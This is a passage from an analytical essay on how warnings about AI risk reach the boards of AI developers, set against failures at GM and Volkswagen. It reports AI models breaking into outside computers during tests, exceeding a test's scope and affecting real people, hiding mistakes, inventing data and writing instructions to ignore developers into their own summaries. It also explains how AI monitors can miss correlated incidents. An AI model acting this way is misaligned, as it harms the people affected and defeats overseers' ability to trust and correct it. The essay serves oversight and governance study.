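Much less is public about how news of AI dangers reaches the boards of Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, the Musk company that bought xAI in February 2026. Google DeepMind is one unit of Alphabet, so bad news from it has to go through two chief executives to reach the board. In the earlier calculation, a seventh handover would cut the share of defects the board hears about from 26% to 21% (0.8^7). Alphabet's and Meta's directors also have large advertising businesses to oversee. Mowshowitz recalls Musk saying that xAI had no safety department because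 everyone was responsible for safety. At GM, employees used the "GM salute", crossing their arms and pointing at others, to show that a problem was someone else's responsibility. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an outside assessment of the AI agents that developers use internally. The participants were Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not xAI.

### How far the comparison holds

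AI developers share several of the conditions that kept the older boards ignorant. Founders have voting control, or a large share of the votes, at every company in the table except OpenAI. The work also moves fast. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. If a board still meets every seven weeks, twice as much can happen between meetings.

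AI developers' own experts also often can't tell what a warning sign means. GM's engineers could have measured the spring in the ignition switch and compared it with the specification. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up research there had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it. An engineer who is honestly unsure has a good reason to wait for more data, and so does every manager above them.

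AI developers publish far more about their own failings than the older companies did. Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long. Mowshowitz, who had doubted that such reports would be useful, found that it revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company did not have to disclose. But he judged it favourably on the assumption that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst, and a director reading a briefing has to assume the same.

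Employees of AI developers also seem more willing to speak publicly than GM's were. Experienced AI researchers can usually find another job, and some entered the field because they feared the technology. Still, the two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring had emailed executives first. Public dissent like this informs directors, but it is also a sign that internal reporting has failed.

The chief executives of AI developers themselves warn of danger. Amodei and Altman both urged the industry to slow down in September 2026, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Winterkorn would probably not have said the same about diesel engines. However, a general warning applies equally to competitors, whereas news of a failed test embarrasses only the company that reports it. An executive can sincerely warn about the industry and still be slow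 to tell the board about a failed test.

All this makes a long deception like Volkswagen's less likely at AI developers, but it protects less against a failure like GM's. People who publish their own mistakes are probably not hiding one big secret from their directors. They can still misunderstand what they have found or fail to connect it with what a colleague knows.

### AI systems that check other AI systems

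AI developers now routinely use some AI systems to inspect others, so part of what a board hears about one system comes from another. None of the four older companies used its product this way.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. An AI search of about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models did, had found the three cases. The search missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic came across a fourth case, from January, while gathering material for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access,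 and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. Claude found the four known cases again and no others as serious.

No team of people could have read 9.2 million transcripts, and Claude has no career to protect. But the four cases were already known, so finding them again was a fairly easy test. The reviewer also came from the same family of models as the systems it reviewed, so it might share their blind spots.

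A director who knows only an AI monitor's average catch rate can't tell how likely it is to miss several similar incidents, because that depends on whether its misses share a cause. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of serious incidents on average, and three similar ones occur. If its misses are independent, the chance that it misses all three is one in a thousand (0.1^3). But if it either always detects this kind of incident or never does, with a 10% chance of never, the chance that it misses all three is one in ten. The average catch rate is 90% in both cases.

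AI systems can also hide things. Fried and Sabin reported that during the training of one OpenAI model, models tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing data. An unreleased model put instructions into summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore messages from developers, and OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In the infusion-pump example, the engineer wrote an honest note before anyone softened it. If an AI agent runs the test and writes the note, it can hide the problem before any person reads about it.

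Outsiders have tested some of the monitoring. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system, and later one METR employee and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities, according to METR. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's review of the company's own risk assessment. Claude raised at least one serious concern, that staff who know what they will measure may, perhaps unintentionally, improve the measured result and not the model. A director could use the review as a second opinion, but it isn't independent, because Anthropic trained Claude.

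### What METR could see and the public could not

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) is the best available check on what a developer's summary leaves out. The reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the August report but had no other access. They examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend.

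Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

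So a director who read only the public version would have been too confident in the monitoring. A rating of "low" would also mislead a director who did not know the reason for it, because limited capability protects a company only until its models' next big improvement. In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk in July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject.

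Even the people writing the reports did not know about some failures. The August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a filter meant to block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). During those months, an executive could have told the board in good faith that the filter was working.

Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review or cut any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. METR has since obtained better terms. From 15 October, six of its staff received almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*).

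The new terms still allow redaction. In November, to avoid helping other AI developers, Anthropic removed most of the evidence about the pace of its research that METR had found most informative. That is a sensible reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but not from Anthropic's directors or trustees, who could receive the full version in confidence and perhaps already do.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The field is small. METR, for example, began as part of a research centre that Christiano founded. METR's critical findings suggest that these ties have not stopped it from criticizing the companies. The complaint about revocable access is harder to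 answer because METR, unlike Volkswagen's monitor, could lose its access whenever Anthropic liked.

### Six predictions

The older cases suggest six things that should happen at AI developers if the comparison is sound.

| Prediction | Mechanism | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Staff will file early warnings as engineering or security matters | The label decides who hears about a problem | Incident records blame a faulty setup and never reach the directors |
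| Directors will first hear of serious failures from outsiders | Insiders lack a vital fact or a reason to look for it | The board's first briefing comes after an outsider's report |
| Release dates will outweigh internal objections | Nobody wants to be the person who delays a launch | A launch goes ahead on time after a written objection, with no new safeguard |
| Executives will misreport what safety bodies approved | Directors seldom check an approval | The board's minutes differ from the safety body's records |
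| Summaries will reassure more than the evidence does | Each handover removes detail | People who read the full evidence are more worried than those who read the summary |
| Directors under a controlling founder will learn of failures but not act | The founder can replace them | Directors resign after a failure, and the founder stays |

There is fairly good evidence for the prediction about labels. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic sent Congress a letter saying its models' break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, and that it later walked the letter back. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its operational security and two alignment problems, which were motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.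 The original label was partly right, because there was a misconfiguration, just as GM's label of "customer convenience" was partly right. It is not known which explanation Anthropic's directors heard first.

Outsiders have played a large part in these discoveries, but they gave companies a reason to search their records, whereas at Volkswagen they exposed something staff had hidden. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of a test in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) examines those runs. The institute knew first because it was running the test. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic found its own earlier break-ins only because OpenAI's troubles prompted it to look. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published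 the date on which its directors first heard, so the prediction about boards remains untested.

The evidence on whether AI developers put release dates ahead of safety is mixed. OpenAI's executives reportedly put release dates ahead of the two employees' warning. But Amodei counts a delay to Anthropic's Mythos model among the costly decisions the company made for safety, and Anthropic has kept an even more capable model for internal use only. An internal model has no launch date, but it can still be dangerous. Mowshowitz reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained that one of its safety frameworks contains no binding rules on internal use. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Directors who ask only about releases could therefore miss the riskiest systems.

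All the evidence that executives misreport approvals comes from OpenAI, and some of it from one disputed conversation, so it would be unwise to assume that executives at other developers do the same. Misreporting of approvals would be the easiest of the six to prevent, because a safety body could send its decisions straight to the directors. METR's reaction to the withheld examples supports the prediction about summaries, though it concerns what the public saw, not what the board saw.

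The prediction about founders has the least evidence. Theranos had a controlling founder. OpenAI did not, but its directors still failed to make their dismissal of Altman last. Employees and investors can protect a chief executive about as well as extra votes can.

### What the state laws tell directors

Three US states have passed laws on the largest AI developers, and California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, contains the rule most useful to directors. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must give employees who work on the most serious risks an anonymous way to report them internally. It must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

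This is a separate reporting channel, and the law also protects employees who use it from retaliation. But it covers violations of the law and catastrophic dangers, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An employee who thinks a test needs better monitoring may not be sure that the channel applies. A quarterly report could also easily have arrived too late in OpenAI's case, because its agents began taking over parts of Hugging Face's systems only 46 days after an internal team noticed the agents' message board.

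The incident-reporting rules mainly inform the state. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require it within 72 hours from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers. A company's lawyers would normally tell the board before reporting a serious incident to a regulator, but Volkswagen's supervisory board apparently found out after the regulators did. An incident report is a clear red flag under Delaware's oversight duty, but only for directors who learn of it.

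Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. It is the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can examine records that no employee has thought to report. As with financial audits, directors will probably learn more from the Illinois audits if they choose the auditor and receive the full findings.
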